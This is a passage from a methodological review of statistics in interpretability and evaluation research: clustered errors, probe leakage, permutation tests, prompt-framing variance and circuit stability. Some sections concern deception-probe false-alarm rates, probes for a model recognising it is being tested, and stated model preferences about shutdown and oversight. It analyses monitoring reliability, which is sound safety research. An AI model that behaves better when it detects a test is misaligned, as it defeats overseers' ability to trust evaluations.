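| 80th percentile | 0.083 | 326 |
| 90th percentile | 0.037 | 485 |
| 95th percentile | 0.027 | 621 |

If the deception probe's scores behaved like these, a threshold set at the 95th percentile of scores from 1,000 sentences would give a false-alarm rate with a standard deviation of 0.87 percentage points. Treating the sentences as independent underestimates this at 0.69 points, and using the effective sample size for the median greatly overestimates it at 1.48 points.

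The correlation between the scores themselves can't be used in place of ρ(p). On SQuAD 2.0, a reading benchmark, Noonan scored how strongly a model favored the label "unanswerable" for each question. The scores of questions on the same paragraph had a correlation of about zero (−0.003), but the correlation between being above the 90th percentile was 0.064. Noonan also constructs an example in which half of all pairs have identical scores and the other half have opposite ones. The correlation between the scores is exactly zero, but the chance that both exceed the 90th percentile is 5%, compared with 1% for independent scores, so ρ(p) is 0.44.

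Clustering does not necessarily matter less at high thresholds, either. Suppose one harmless document in a hundred is about explosives and sets off the probe on half of its tokens, while the other 99 never set it off. The false-alarm rate is only 0.5%, but the correlation between alarms on two tokens of the same document is about 0.5. Noonan's method therefore needs ρ at the threshold the developer plans to use.

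The developer can replace each score with 1 if it is above the threshold and 0 if not, then apply Miller's clustered formula with the correction for few clusters. Noonan's estimator amounts to this, and on the 946 documents it predicted effective sample sizes within 8% of the measured ones. Estimating ρ(p) by analysis of variance and putting it into the design effect formula did worse, giving an effective sample size of 428 at the 95th percentile instead of 621. The two methods weight documents differently, which matters when scores are more strongly correlated within some documents than within others.

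A developer who needs a guarantee instead of an estimate can use a bound that holds for any pattern of correlation within documents, but it requires a lot of data. With documents like Noonan's, the developer would need about 16,000 sentences to be 95% sure that the false-alarm rate is no higher than 5%, and even then the threshold would be close to the highest score in the sample.

These calculations concern the share of sentences or tokens that set off the alarm. If one alarm is enough to send a whole document for review, the developer should instead record each document's highest score and use those scores to set the threshold. Each document then counts as one observation, so correlation within documents no longer affects the standard error.

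### Top-activating examples and automatic descriptions

To find out what a feature represents, researchers usually read the passages on which it is most active. Cagnetta and Acevedo found features that stay active for tens of tokens, so one passage could easily supply all of the top ten tokens. The examples would look consistent but show only that the feature responds to something in that passage. Researchers can address this by allowing one example per document and reporting how many documents the feature fired in. There seems to be no published count of how many documents the top examples usually come from.

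Models have too many features for people to read examples of each one, so researchers often have one language model describe each feature and another score the description by how well it predicts the feature's activity. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) studied how stable these scores are, using about 250 features from each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They varied the text collection, the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the description, and its wording.

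They measured stability with an intraclass correlation, ρ, treating each feature's scores as a cluster. A high ρ is good here because it means the score depends on the feature and not on the circumstances of the test.

| Score | What the second model does | ρ across new draws of examples (Pythia, Apertus) | ρ across rewordings (Pythia, Apertus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts the activation at each token | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.86, 0.93 |
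| Detection | Picks out the texts that activate the feature | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.82, 0.93 |
| Fuzzing | Judges whether the marked tokens are the right ones | 0.35, 0.16 | 0.24, 0.27 |
| Purity | Labels texts, to check whether high activations are specific to the concept | −0.01, −0.08 | 0.65, 0.85 |

A feature's simulation score hardly changed when the researchers reworded the description, but it varied essentially at random from one draw of examples to the next. Someone who scored five rewordings on the same examples would get five similar results and could easily mistake their agreement for confirmation. Under most of the scores, the ten or twenty best features from one draw overlapped with those from another about as much as expected by chance.

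Averaging over several draws helps if ρ is above zero. A detection score on Pythia-160M would need 14 draws to reach a reliability of 0.75, by the reliability formula from the discussion of DiagnosticIQ. A simulation score would need about 80 draws to reach the same reliability, even if ρ were at the top of its 95% interval (0.036).

van der Ben and colleagues go on to argue that these scores can't reliably compare types of sparse autoencoder on a single text collection and draw. On Pythia-160M, the draw accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%. This seems too pessimistic about averages. If the luck of the draw is independent between features, averaging over 250 of them shrinks it by a factor of almost 16. The largest difference they found between two types was 0.44 standard deviations, and with 250 independent features of each type,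 its standard error would be only about 0.09.

The choice of text collection is a more serious problem for averages, because it can move all the features' scores together. The average simulation score on Pythia-160M ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 across four collections, so studies that use different collections are hard to compare. The features of one autoencoder may not be independent either, and nobody seems to have measured how strongly their scores are correlated. The researchers recommend reporting the text collection, the number of draws and at least one measure of stability. This would be useful even if their conclusion about averages is wrong.

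### Attention heads within layers

The parts of a network can be clustered too. Many models have 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, but these 1,024 heads are not independent observations, because heads in the same layer receive the same input and many properties of heads change with depth.

In *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, Bayram (2026) asked whether retrieval heads, which copy information from far back in the text, differ from other heads in "utility", a measure of the size of the weights a head uses to look up earlier tokens. In LLaMA-2-7B, the retrieval heads' utility was 0.47 standard deviations higher, and a naive t-test gave a p-value of 0.000007.

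Bayram then shuffled the labels "retrieval" and "other" within each layer 10,000 times and counted how often the shuffled labels produced a difference as large as the real one. The p-value rose to 0.43. In two other models, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-2-7B, the differences were about as large (−0.49 and +0.50) but remained significant, with p-values of 0.0003 and 0.0001.

Bayram describes the LLaMA-2 result as pseudoreplication, but shuffling within layers does more than correct the standard error, because it treats the layers as strata and removes any difference between them. Suppose a network has two layers of five heads. Every head in the first layer has a utility of 10, and four of them are retrieval heads. Every head in the second has a utility of 5, and one is a retrieval head. Retrieval heads average 9 and the others 6, a gap of 3. Every shuffle within layers gives the same gap, so the p-value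 is 1. The gap is real, but it comes entirely from which layer the retrieval heads are in. Something like this probably happened in LLaMA-2, where the correlation between utility and retrieval was only 0.06 once Bayram controlled for layer.

In this example the shuffled gaps are centred on 3, not zero, so a test should measure how far the real gap is from that centre. Bayram's test apparently compares the sizes of the gaps instead, judging by the p-value of 0.9998 for the fourth model, LLaMA-3.1-8B. That p-value means that almost every shuffle produced a larger gap than the real one. If labels and utility were unrelated within layers, a valid test would give a p-value that high about once in 5,000 times.

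A likelier explanation is that LLaMA-3.1's retrieval heads are mostly in high-utility layers but have lower utility than other heads in the same layers, so the two effects nearly cancel. The correlation after controlling for layer was −0.15, close to Qwen's −0.21. A correctly centred test would probably find an effect in LLaMA-3.1, where Bayram reports none.

Shuffling single heads also assumes that the heads in a layer are interchangeable. In Qwen2.5-7B, heads share some of their weights in groups of seven. Groups with any retrieval heads contain only 2.1 on average, from which Bayram concludes that retrieval heads are spread across the groups. But that average would be about 1.25 if the 59 retrieval heads were scattered at random among the model's 784 heads. Some of the excess may arise because retrieval heads favour certain layers, but it could also mean that heads in a group tend to be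 alike. Shuffling whole groups within layers would account for that similarity, but Bayram doesn't report such a test.

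## Testing probes when training and test examples are near-copies

Correlated data can mislead researchers in two ways when they train a probe on some activations and test it on others. If the test examples resemble each other, the probe's score is right on average but its confidence interval is too narrow. The second error, called leakage, occurs when test examples resemble training examples, and it makes the score too high because the probe can do well on a text if it was trained on a near-copy.

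The usual way to prevent leakage is a grouped split, which puts each cluster entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data. Test examples within a cluster are still correlated, so the standard error also has to account for clustering. Suppose a grouped split leaves 200 test texts, ten versions of each of 20 stories, and the probe gets 75% of them right with ρ = 0.5. The naive standard error is 3.1 percentage points, but the correct one is 7.2. Clustered standard errors can't replace the grouped split, because they widen the interval without correcting an accuracy estimate that leakage has biased. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), which tests whether a probe can predict whether a model will answer correctly, splits its data by question and also bootstraps whole questions.

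### A probe dataset built from templates

Suppose a researcher wants a probe that detects lying. They write 50 short stories with a lying speaker and 50 with an honest one, make ten versions of each by changing the names and places, and record one activation for each of the 1,000 texts. As a worst case, suppose these activations identify the story but contain no information about lying.

A random split puts 800 texts in the training data and 200 in the test data, so a typical test text has about seven other versions of its story in the training data. A nearest-neighbour probe gives each test text the label of the most similar training text, which is another version of the same story, so it scores 100%. With a grouped split, the probe is trained on 80 stories and tested on 20 new ones. The most similar training text then comes from a different story, and the probe scores 50%.

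The effect of a random split depends on how the labels are arranged within each story:

| Versions of one story | Random split | Grouped split |
|---|---|---|
| Ten versions, all with the same label | 100% | 50% |
| Two versions, one lying and one honest | 10% | 50% |
| Ten versions, each labelled by a coin toss | 50% | 50% |

In the second row, a test text's partner is in the training data 80% of the time, and the probe copies the partner's label, which is always wrong for the test text. The probe guesses on the other 20% and gets half of them right, so its overall accuracy is 10%.

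Most probes are linear and don't simply copy the labels of the nearest training examples. But activations often have thousands of dimensions, so a linear probe trained on a few hundred texts can fit the peculiarities of each one. Near-copies of those texts in the test set then inflate its score.

The grouped score estimates how well the probe would do on new stories. If the random score is higher, the probe probably gained from recognising stories, although training on a wider variety of them may also have helped. If the two scores agree, there may be no leakage, the real signal may be too strong for leakage to matter, or the groups may be too small, leaving related texts in both the training and test sets.

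Anglin notes that there is no need to split by person if the classifier will be used only on texts by people in its training data, because their personal quirks are then useful information.

### How a score falls below chance

The NQ-Swap dataset pairs questions with passages edited to replace the correct answer with a different one, so that the passage contradicts what a model remembers. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained probes to detect this conflict from 852 activations. Each example came in two versions, one with a conflict and one without. The probe at layer 8 was right only 24.4% of the time when a random split separated the two versions, compared with 56% when Yen kept each pair together.

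In the second row of the table, the two versions have nearly the same activation but opposite labels, so whatever the probe learns about the wording of one version pushes it toward the wrong label on the other. A score of 24% looks wrong, but if leakage lowered a good probe's score from 85% to 75%, probably nobody would notice.

*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) reports that leakage in one dataset distorted probe accuracy in both directions. Each data point was a conversation with two possible final replies, one of which a person had preferred. In the first version of the paper, a probe that read the difference between the two replies' activations picked the preferred reply 84.5% of the time, while a probe that judged replies one at a time was right 21.75% of the time. Kirin concluded that the model represents preference as a comparison between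 replies.

Both probes had been tested on rows made from their own training pairs. For single replies, the other row in the pair shared the whole conversation but had the opposite label, which explains the score below chance. For differences, subtracting in the other order reverses every sign and the label, so a linear probe that fits one row also fits the reversed row. When Kirin split the data by pair, the scores became 61.5% and 54.9%. Kirin also changed how the code shortens long conversations, but this had a much smaller effect. The single-reply probe scored 60.8% when used to rank the same pairs, so the evidence for a comparison had disappeared.

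### When grouping changes almost nothing

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, also used pairs with opposite labels, but found almost no leakage. They gave models multi-step arithmetic problems in which an earlier step was either correct or wrong, and trained probes to detect the wrong steps. Keeping all versions of a problem on the same side of the train-test split changed the probes' AUROC by at most 0.003 in any of five models. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random example with a wrong step above a random example with a correct one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

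The main difference from NQ-Swap at layer 8 is that the signal is stronger. The AUROC was above 0.99 with either split, so the quirks of individual problems could make little difference to it. But all 500 problems came from 12 templates, and the grouped split only kept examples of the same problem together, so every template can appear in both the training and test sets. Goel and colleagues' claim that the result rules out memorised template structure is therefore too strong. They did show that the probe detects kinds of error that were absent from its training data, with an AUROC above 0.91 in every case. Holding out whole templates would be an easy further check.

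When a signal is strong, leakage can look more important than it was. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, fine-tuned one copy of a model on right answers and another on wrong ones, then trained probes to tell their activations apart. As a control, Zolfaghari fine-tuned two copies on random data unrelated to honesty. The probe still separated them almost perfectly, which looked suspicious, and some activations were exact duplicates that the random split had placed in both the training and test sets. But after Zolfaghari grouped the duplicates, the control AUROC was still 0.99 to 1.00, because fine-tuning changes activations detectably whatever the training data contain, and the probe could separate the copies from that change alone. In the main experiment, grouping by question lowered the AUROC by at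 most 0.019, although the same probes did little better than chance on reworded questions.

In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) found that random splitting raised the AUROC by at most 0.011 over grouped splitting. Their dataset's design kept the gap small. They put words such as "man" and "woman" into the same 340 sentence contexts, so recognising a context gave a probe almost no information about the label, much as in the third row of the table. They warn that ordinary text lacks this protection, and suggest using the gap between random and grouped scores as an easy way to measure leakage.

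*Learning to Read Out* (2026) uses probes to sort a model's vocabulary into categories. Under a random split, 37% of the positive test tokens had a variant of the same word in the probe's training data. Keeping all variants of a word on the same side of the split lowered the median probe accuracy at the end of the model's training from 87.4% to 84.1%. For one category, accuracy fell to exactly 50% at every stage of the model's training, so its apparent signal had come entirely from the variants.

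The effect of duplicates varies too much to correct a published score by subtracting a standard amount. In *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026), a study of software that sorts company purchases by their descriptions, duplicates raised accuracy by 0.8 to 8.6 points. On one dataset, grouping the duplicates lowered a nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy by 8.6 points and a fine-tuned language model's by 3.4.

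A clean split between training and test data also doesn't show what a probe detects. *PRISM* (2026) audits a published probe meant to detect whether a model knows it is being tested. The probe had 95.1% accuracy, but in the released code, 194 of 685 positive test examples also appeared word for word in the training data. A classifier that only counts the words in the same sentences scored 96.5% with these duplicates and 96.0% without them. Since word counts are enough to score this well even without duplicates, the probe may be detecting words like "test" and "hypothetical" instead of an internal state.

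### An interval for accuracy

After a grouped split, the test set is like a small benchmark, and a probe's accuracy needs a clustered interval. Anglin recommends the Wilson interval, or a similar one, with an adjusted sample size:

adjusted n = (n/D) × (1.96/t)²

Here D is the design effect and t is the cutoff from the t distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of clusters minus one. Suppose a probe is right on 90% of 600 test texts, 30 from each of 20 people, with ρ = 0.1. Then D is 3.9 and t is 2.09, so the adjusted sample size is 135. The Wilson interval runs from 84% to 94%, compared with 87% to 92% if all 600 texts were independent.

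Anglin simulated data much like these, with ρ near 0.11 and between 5 and 50 people. Unadjusted 95% intervals contained the true value about 65% of the time. With 20 people, correcting for the design effect raised coverage to 93.0%, and also using the t cutoff raised it to 94.7%.

The best bootstrap depended on the number of texts per person. With 20 people and 30 texts each, the cluster bootstrap gave 91.7% coverage and the nested bootstrap gave 94.7%. The nested bootstrap tends to overstate the standard error, which roughly made up for having few people. With three texts each, it made the intervals wider than necessary. Both coverage figures include a fix for scores near 100%, in which Anglin adds an imaginary person with one right and one wrong answer before resampling.

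Recall, the share of positive texts that a probe catches, depends only on the positive texts. If 60 of the 600 texts are positive, three from each person, D falls to 1.2 and the effective sample size is 50. Clustering widens the interval only slightly, but the interval is still wide because there are so few positives.

### An interval for AUROC

Anglin's simulations of clustered data don't cover AUROC, but Miller's shortcut of adding up deviations within each cluster extends to it. For each positive example, let V be the share of negatives that it outscores. For each negative example, let W be the share of positives that outscore it. Both V and W average to the AUROC, A. With n₊ positives and n₋ negatives:

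variance of A = sum over clusters of [(sum of V − A)/n₊ + (sum of W − A)/n₋]²

Suppose a probe scores the lying and honest versions of three stories at 9 and 6, 5 and 2, and 7 and 4. The lying text scores higher in eight of the nine comparisons between a lying text and an honest one, so the AUROC is 0.89. The standard error would be 0.13 if the six texts were independent, but clustering by story reduces it to 0.09. This happens because a story that raises both scores makes its lying version easier to rank correctly and its honest version harder, and these effects partly cancel. If the probe worked well on some stories and badly on others, clustering would increase the standard error instead.

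A cluster bootstrap also works. Yen used one for an AUROC based on 67 positive texts about 63 people and got an interval of 0.866 to 0.939. Treating the texts as independent gave 0.863 to 0.940. This agreement is expected, because the scarce positives contribute most of the uncertainty and there was only about one positive text per person.

These intervals apply to one trained probe. To include variation from which training data were sampled, an analyst can resample clusters and retrain the probe each time. The bootstrap can draw the same cluster more than once, and all copies must stay on the same side of the train-test split to avoid leakage.

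### Why the spread across folds is not a standard error

Many probe studies use five-fold cross-validation. They divide the data into five parts, or folds, train a probe on four of them and test it on the fifth, and repeat this until every fold has been used for testing. They then report the average score "±" the standard deviation of the five scores. Goel and colleagues, for example, report an AUROC of 0.998 ± 0.005 for one model. The 0.005 measures how much the score varies from fold to fold and isn't the standard error of the average.

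Dividing by √5 would give the right standard error if the five scores were independent, but with random folds and clustered data they aren't. Suppose a probe is 70% accurate on 1,000 texts from 100 templates with ρ = 0.3, like the arithmetic benchmark, where the true standard error was 2.8 points. The scores on random folds of 200 texts would have a standard deviation of about 3.2 points, and dividing that by √5 gives 1.45, the same as the naive standard error. Nearly every template appears in every fold, so the particular templates the author happened to write shift all five scores together, without adding to the spread between them.

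Grouped folds put different templates in each fold, which brings the estimate close to 2.8 points on average. The estimate is still noisy because it comes from five numbers, so the t cutoff is 2.78. It also misses some uncertainty, because any two of the five probes share three quarters of their training data.

Repeating the cross-validation with new random folds doesn't help, because it reuses the same data. Hai and Li tested this by running their whole procedure on random noise, where every detection is a false alarm. When they treated five repetitions as independent, a test at the 5% level gave false alarms 22% to 32% of the time. When they corrected that mistake, the rate was still 7% to 11%, because cross-validation had made the AUROC 1.17 to 1.31 times as variable as the standard formula assumes. They now multiply the formula's standard deviation by 1.4, which brought false alarms below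 5%, but this multiplier may not suit other procedures. A single grouped test set avoids the problem but tests on fewer examples.

### Permutation tests that keep groups intact

A permutation test estimates how high a probe would score if the labels had nothing to do with the activations. The researcher shuffles the labels many times, repeats the analysis each time, and counts how often the result is at least as high as the real one. The shuffles have to preserve the arrangement of labels within clusters:

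- If all versions of a story have the same label, shuffle the labels among stories, so that the versions change together.
- If each story has one lying and one honest version, toss a coin for each story to decide whether to swap its two labels.
- If the researcher assigned labels at random within each story, shuffle them within each story.

After each shuffle, the researcher uses the same grouped split to repeat every step that used the labels, including training the probe and choosing the layer. The p-value is (1 + the number of shuffles that did at least as well as the real labels)/(1 + the number of shuffles). With three lying and three honest stories, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so the p-value can't be meaningfully lower than 0.05.

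Shuffling the labels of individual texts would break up the clusters and make the shuffled scores vary too little. It would also hide leakage. In the worst-case example with ten versions of each story, one version's label would no longer predict another's, so the shuffled scores would be about 50% and the leaky score of 100% would look highly significant. The near-chance baseline that many papers report from shuffled labels is therefore no evidence against leakage. Shuffling labels between whole stories, so that all versions of a story still share a label, leaves the copying intact. Under the same random split, the shuffled scores would also be 100%, and the leaky score would correctly not be significant.

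A significant permutation test may still provide little evidence about a particular probe. Yen applied the NQ-Swap probe to a new task, distinguishing 108 cases where a model corrected a false date in a biography from 62 where it copied the date. To account for testing 21 layers, Yen recorded the highest AUROC across the layers after each of 2,000 shuffles. None reached the real maximum of 0.98, which gives a p-value of 0.0005.

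But Yen also replaced the probe with random directions. At the last layer, where the probe did best, their AUROCs ranged from 0.09 to 0.91. If the labels had been unrelated to the activations, about 95% would have fallen between 0.41 and 0.59. The two kinds of case differ in so many ways that an arbitrary direction often separates them. After a correction for the number of layers, the probe beat random directions only at the last layer, and only for two of the three methods Yen used to draw them.

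## When the prompt, the model or the analysis is the real sample

Evaluations usually give every item the same instructions, and many interpretability studies examine one model with one method. If the claim is about a concept such as deception, or about language models in general, all the data belong to a single cluster, so the sample size is one however many items the researcher scored. As with Hurlbert's leaf bags, the data can't show how much the result would change with another prompt or model, so no standard error calculated from them can include that variation. Ignoring it is Clark's language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, with prompts or models in place of words.

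### Generalizability theory

Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out generalizability theory in a 1972 book. The theory deals with measurements that depend on how the researcher takes them. The researcher names the object of measurement, such as the model, and the facets, which are conditions that could have been different, such as the prompt wording and the items. If every model answers every item under every wording, the facets are crossed, and the researcher can estimate how much of the variance comes from each facet and each combination of facets.

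As in a paired comparison, difficulty that all the models share cancels out. Rankings change only when a wording or an item suits some models better than others. With k wordings and n items, the error variance in a model's standing relative to the others is

σ²(model × wording)/k + σ²(model × item)/n + σ²(remainder)/(kn)

and the variance of the gap between two models is twice that. The model-by-wording term doesn't contain n, so no number of items can reduce it.

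The generalizability coefficient is the same reliability as before, with models in place of DiagnosticIQ's rules:

reliability = σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + error variance]

Researchers conventionally ask for at least 0.8.

Suppose models' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 3 points, the model-by-wording effects have one of 4 points, and the model-by-item effects and the remainder have one of 30 points each. The naive standard error counts only the items:

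| Wordings | Items | True standard error of a gap | Naive standard error | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 8.2 | 6.0 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 6.0 | 1.9 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 5.7 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 10, shared out among the items | 1,000 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 0.73 |

With one wording, the naive interval's coverage falls as the benchmark grows, from 85% with 100 items to 47% with 1,000 and 16% with 10,000. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* reports the same pattern in simulations and in data from Chatbot Arena. The design in the last row of the table requires no extra answers, because each item still appears only once, with one of ten wordings chosen at random.

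Wording doesn't always matter this much. In the same study, accuracy on MMLU ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings, and all the terms involving wording made up 2.7% of the variance of the average score. On a safety benchmark, wording alone contributed less than 0.5%, while the choice of judge contributed 43.8%. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) also reports little variance from its three prompting strategies, though three is a small sample. A pilot that varies everything the claim is meant to cover can show an evaluator where to spend the budget.

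The MMLU wordings all asked for the same thing. Prompts that are supposed to express a concept can differ much more.

### Thirty-six ways to announce a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters because a model that recognizes a test might behave better in tests than in use. To look for it, researchers often average a model's activations over prompts that announce an evaluation and over prompts that describe ordinary use, then use the difference between the two averages as a probe. The prompts that announce an evaluation could be worded in many ways.

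In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six evaluation framings and six deployment framings and paired each evaluation framing with each deployment framing, making 36 pairs. The task text was identical within each pair. Noël built a probe from each pair in each of four Qwen2.5 models, which had 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and scored every probe on the same 400 items. The score is the AUROC's distance from 0.5 at the best layer, so 0 is guessing and 0.5 is perfect.

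Three of the pairs used the same evaluation framing, which described a trial monitored by an oversight team. Only the deployment framing differed:

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log of model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a live task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Model behind a production API | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
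| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who happened to write about an agent would conclude that larger models are more aware of being tested, while one who wrote about a chat would conclude the opposite. Across all 36 pairs, the correlations ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive and 15 negative.

Differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores. With the variance between models set to 1, Noël's figures imply a framing-by-model variance of about 46 and an item-by-model variance of about 3.4 for a block of 100 items. Reliability is therefore 1/(1 + 46), or 0.021, with one framing and unlimited items, and 1/(1 + 3.4/4), or 0.541, with unlimited framings and the existing four blocks of items.

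With only four models, however, scores that are normally distributed and unrelated to model size are equally likely to have any correlation with size between −1 and +1. A correlation has to be above +0.95 or below −0.95 to be significant at the 5% level, so neither +0.94 nor −0.82 is significant. The correlations vary about as widely as we would expect if size didn't matter.

Noël checked that the trends weren't noise from the items by splitting the items in half. The 36 slopes from one half closely matched those from the other, with a correlation of 0.87 after adjusting for each half having fewer items. This shows that these framings reliably favour particular models among the four tested, but because both halves used the same models, it doesn't show that a framing would produce the same trend in others.

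Low reliability can also mean that the models barely differ. After Noël averaged over the framings, the four models' scores differed by only 0.023, so ranking them would be hard even with a good instrument. Results on six Qwen3 models and four OLMo-2 models were less extreme. The correlation was again positive under some framings and negative under others, but the model accounted for 3.2% of the variance in the Qwen3 set and 13.1% in the OLMo-2 set. For OLMo-2, ten framings would be enough for a reliability of 0.8.

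Noël wrote all the framings, and a more varied set produces a larger framing component. Noël acknowledges that the 36 pairs were designed, not sampled from what researchers write. The pairs also share parts, so treating them as 36 independent framings more than doubles the estimated reliability of the full design. Whether the set is too varied depends on the claim. Someone who cares only about private chats has no reason to average over API traffic, but a claim about "deployment" has to cover both.

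The probes' directions are stronger evidence because they don't depend on a trend across four models. In ten models from four families, two probes built from the same framings but different items pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine of 0.9995. Probes built from different framings had an average cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Adding items would only have made the estimate of the direction for one framing more precise.

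### Two published studies, reanalysed

Two earlier studies disagree about whether these scores rise or fall with model size. Chaudhary and colleagues found in 2025 that they rise, with a correlation of 0.60 across 15 models, while Manek's 2026 study of 11 models found the opposite trend. Noël attributes the disagreement to framing, since both correlations lie within the range from the 36 pairs. This is weak evidence because that range, −0.99 to +0.94, includes almost any correlation. The way the data were stored may also explain the disagreement. Two of the released score files store layers and items in swapped order, and the sign of the published trend depends on which order the authors intended.

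The rising trend remained after the only correction Noël could apply. Choosing the best of many layers inflates every score, but by similar amounts in small and large models, so subtracting the inflation lowered the correlation only from 0.60 to 0.56. Noël couldn't test other framings on those 15 models with the released data.

Manek's other claim, that the best layer shifts as models grow, was less well supported. When Noël resampled the items, the best layer moved across 26% of the network in the median case and up to 83%. Many layers score almost equally well, so small changes in the data determine which one scores highest.

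Noël also had to guess at details that published descriptions leave out, such as which layers to include and whether to drop tokens that contain only spaces. Differences among twelve versions of the analysis, all consistent with one description, accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other component, so the analysis can be a facet too.

### A handful of prompt formats, a handful of models

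In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) asked a similar question about models' stated preferences. Hung asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown and human oversight, using five prompt formats and running each format five times. In one format, the model chose between two outcomes. In another, it stated how much of one outcome it would trade for the other. Three models gave too many unusable answers, so the main analysis covers the other five.

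The format changed 87.6% of the variance that distinguished one model's preferences from another's. Noise alone makes this figure greater than zero, and it averaged 28% in simulated data with no format effect. The reliability of a model's ranking of the outcomes was 0.35. Hung estimates that unlimited repeats would raise it only to 0.42, while doubling the number of formats would raise it to 0.52. Reaching 0.8 would take about 38 formats.

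Even that may be too optimistic, because formats can nearly duplicate each other. Asking for a choice and asking the model to predict its choice gave rankings that correlated at 0.99, and two other formats correlated at 0.86, so the five formats were closer to three independent ones. However, one preference was consistent across formats. Whether a model would rather keep or lose human oversight had a reliability of 0.89.

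When an evaluation covers only a few models, the reliability of their rankings is uncertain. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested whether models keep their relative positions when the safety benchmark or the scaffold (the software that manages a model's prompts and tools) changes. With five models, four scaffolds and four benchmarks, the estimated reliability was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88, so the rankings could be worthless or quite dependable.

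### How much circuits change

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that supposedly performs a task. Automatic methods for finding circuits typically estimate how much each connection affects the output, average this over some prompts, and keep the connections with the largest average effects. The resulting diagram usually includes no measure of uncertainty.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated this process on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. The three tasks were simple, such as working out which of two people in a story received something. They compared circuits by Jaccard similarity, counting connections instead of words:

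| What changed | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Prompts resampled with replacement | 0.56 |
| New prompts of the same kind | 0.79 |
| Reworded prompts | 0.80 |

At an overlap of 0.56, two circuits of 20 connections share about 14. Resampling changed the circuits more than new prompts did, which is odd because the bootstrap is supposed to imitate drawing new prompts. Perhaps the duplicates in each resample push connections near the cutoff in or out too easily. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap across at least 100 resamples exceeds 0.8. If the prompts come from templates, it would make sense to resample whole templates.

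Changing the method's settings had a larger effect. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, the overlap with a typical circuit fell as low as 0.09 on one task and 0.07 on another. The 0.07 is less concerning because it comes from comparing circuits of only nine and six connections, with one in common. Every circuit for that task was also a poor explanation, disagreeing with the full model on at least 69% of prompts.

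### Different circuits, same mechanism?

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue that different circuits don't necessarily reflect different mechanisms. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models as the models continued a repeated sequence of words. They kept the task and method the same but used common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The average overlap between circuits ranged from 0.37 to 0.79 depending on the model, and was slightly higher when the words were of similar frequency.

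The differences between circuits seem to come mostly from a method selecting among interchangeable connections, rather than from models using different mechanisms for rare words. Adding the connections found for only one set of words to a shared core raised accuracy on other words by 81% to 97% as much as on the original words. In the four larger models, swapping activations between prompts with common and rare words worked almost as well as swapping within a set.

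To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small networks to follow two different rules and confirmed that the rules relied on different components. Circuits for the two rules had an overlap of 0.21, and connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement largely reproduced the main result, but not the finding that rare words need larger circuits.

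Their 75 circuits came from only five models, so they aren't 75 independent observations. Across all the circuits, circuit size had a correlation of 0.96 with the share of connections common to every set of words, but within single models the average correlation was 0.01. The pooled correlation therefore reflects differences between the models.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) instead varied the analysis of one task on GPT-2 small. It crossed seven kinds of choice, including the method's objective, the way connections were disabled and the measure of success. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A program turned each circuit into a standard statement about its size and the layers it mostly uses, of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act.

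Pairs of combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time, and the median pair of circuits had 4% overlap. The most common statement pointed to early layers and the next most common to late ones. Much of the disagreement came from circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. Among circuits of equal size, the main layers still differed in 27% of pairs, compared with 38% for random circuits. Holding the random choice of prompts fixed lowered the 73.2% to only 73.1%, while fixing the measure of success lowered it to 59.4%. Resampling prompts would therefore have missed nearly all of the variation.

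Mahale argues that these circuits are not interchangeable, because they got different prompts right. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on a prompt 60% of the time, barely more than expected by chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

This contradicts Makou and colleagues less directly than it seems to. About a third of Mahale's circuits had only ten connections, and the smallest circuits had an accuracy of about 51%. Circuits that are close to guessing will have a kappa near zero whatever they have in common. Makou and colleagues found that their circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples in the four larger models, but circuits that are 88% to 96% accurate would agree on 79% to 92% even if their errors were unrelated. Neither agreement figure is much evidence about mechanisms. The transfer and swapping tests are better evidence, but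 Mahale didn't run them.

The two studies also vary different things. Changing the words could easily leave the mechanism alone, while changing the analysis yields circuits that explain different amounts of the behaviour. Mahale's sample for claims about circuit discovery in general is one model and one task. The narrow 95% interval around the 73.2%, from 72.5% to 73.8%, applies only to this grid of choices.

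### Null models

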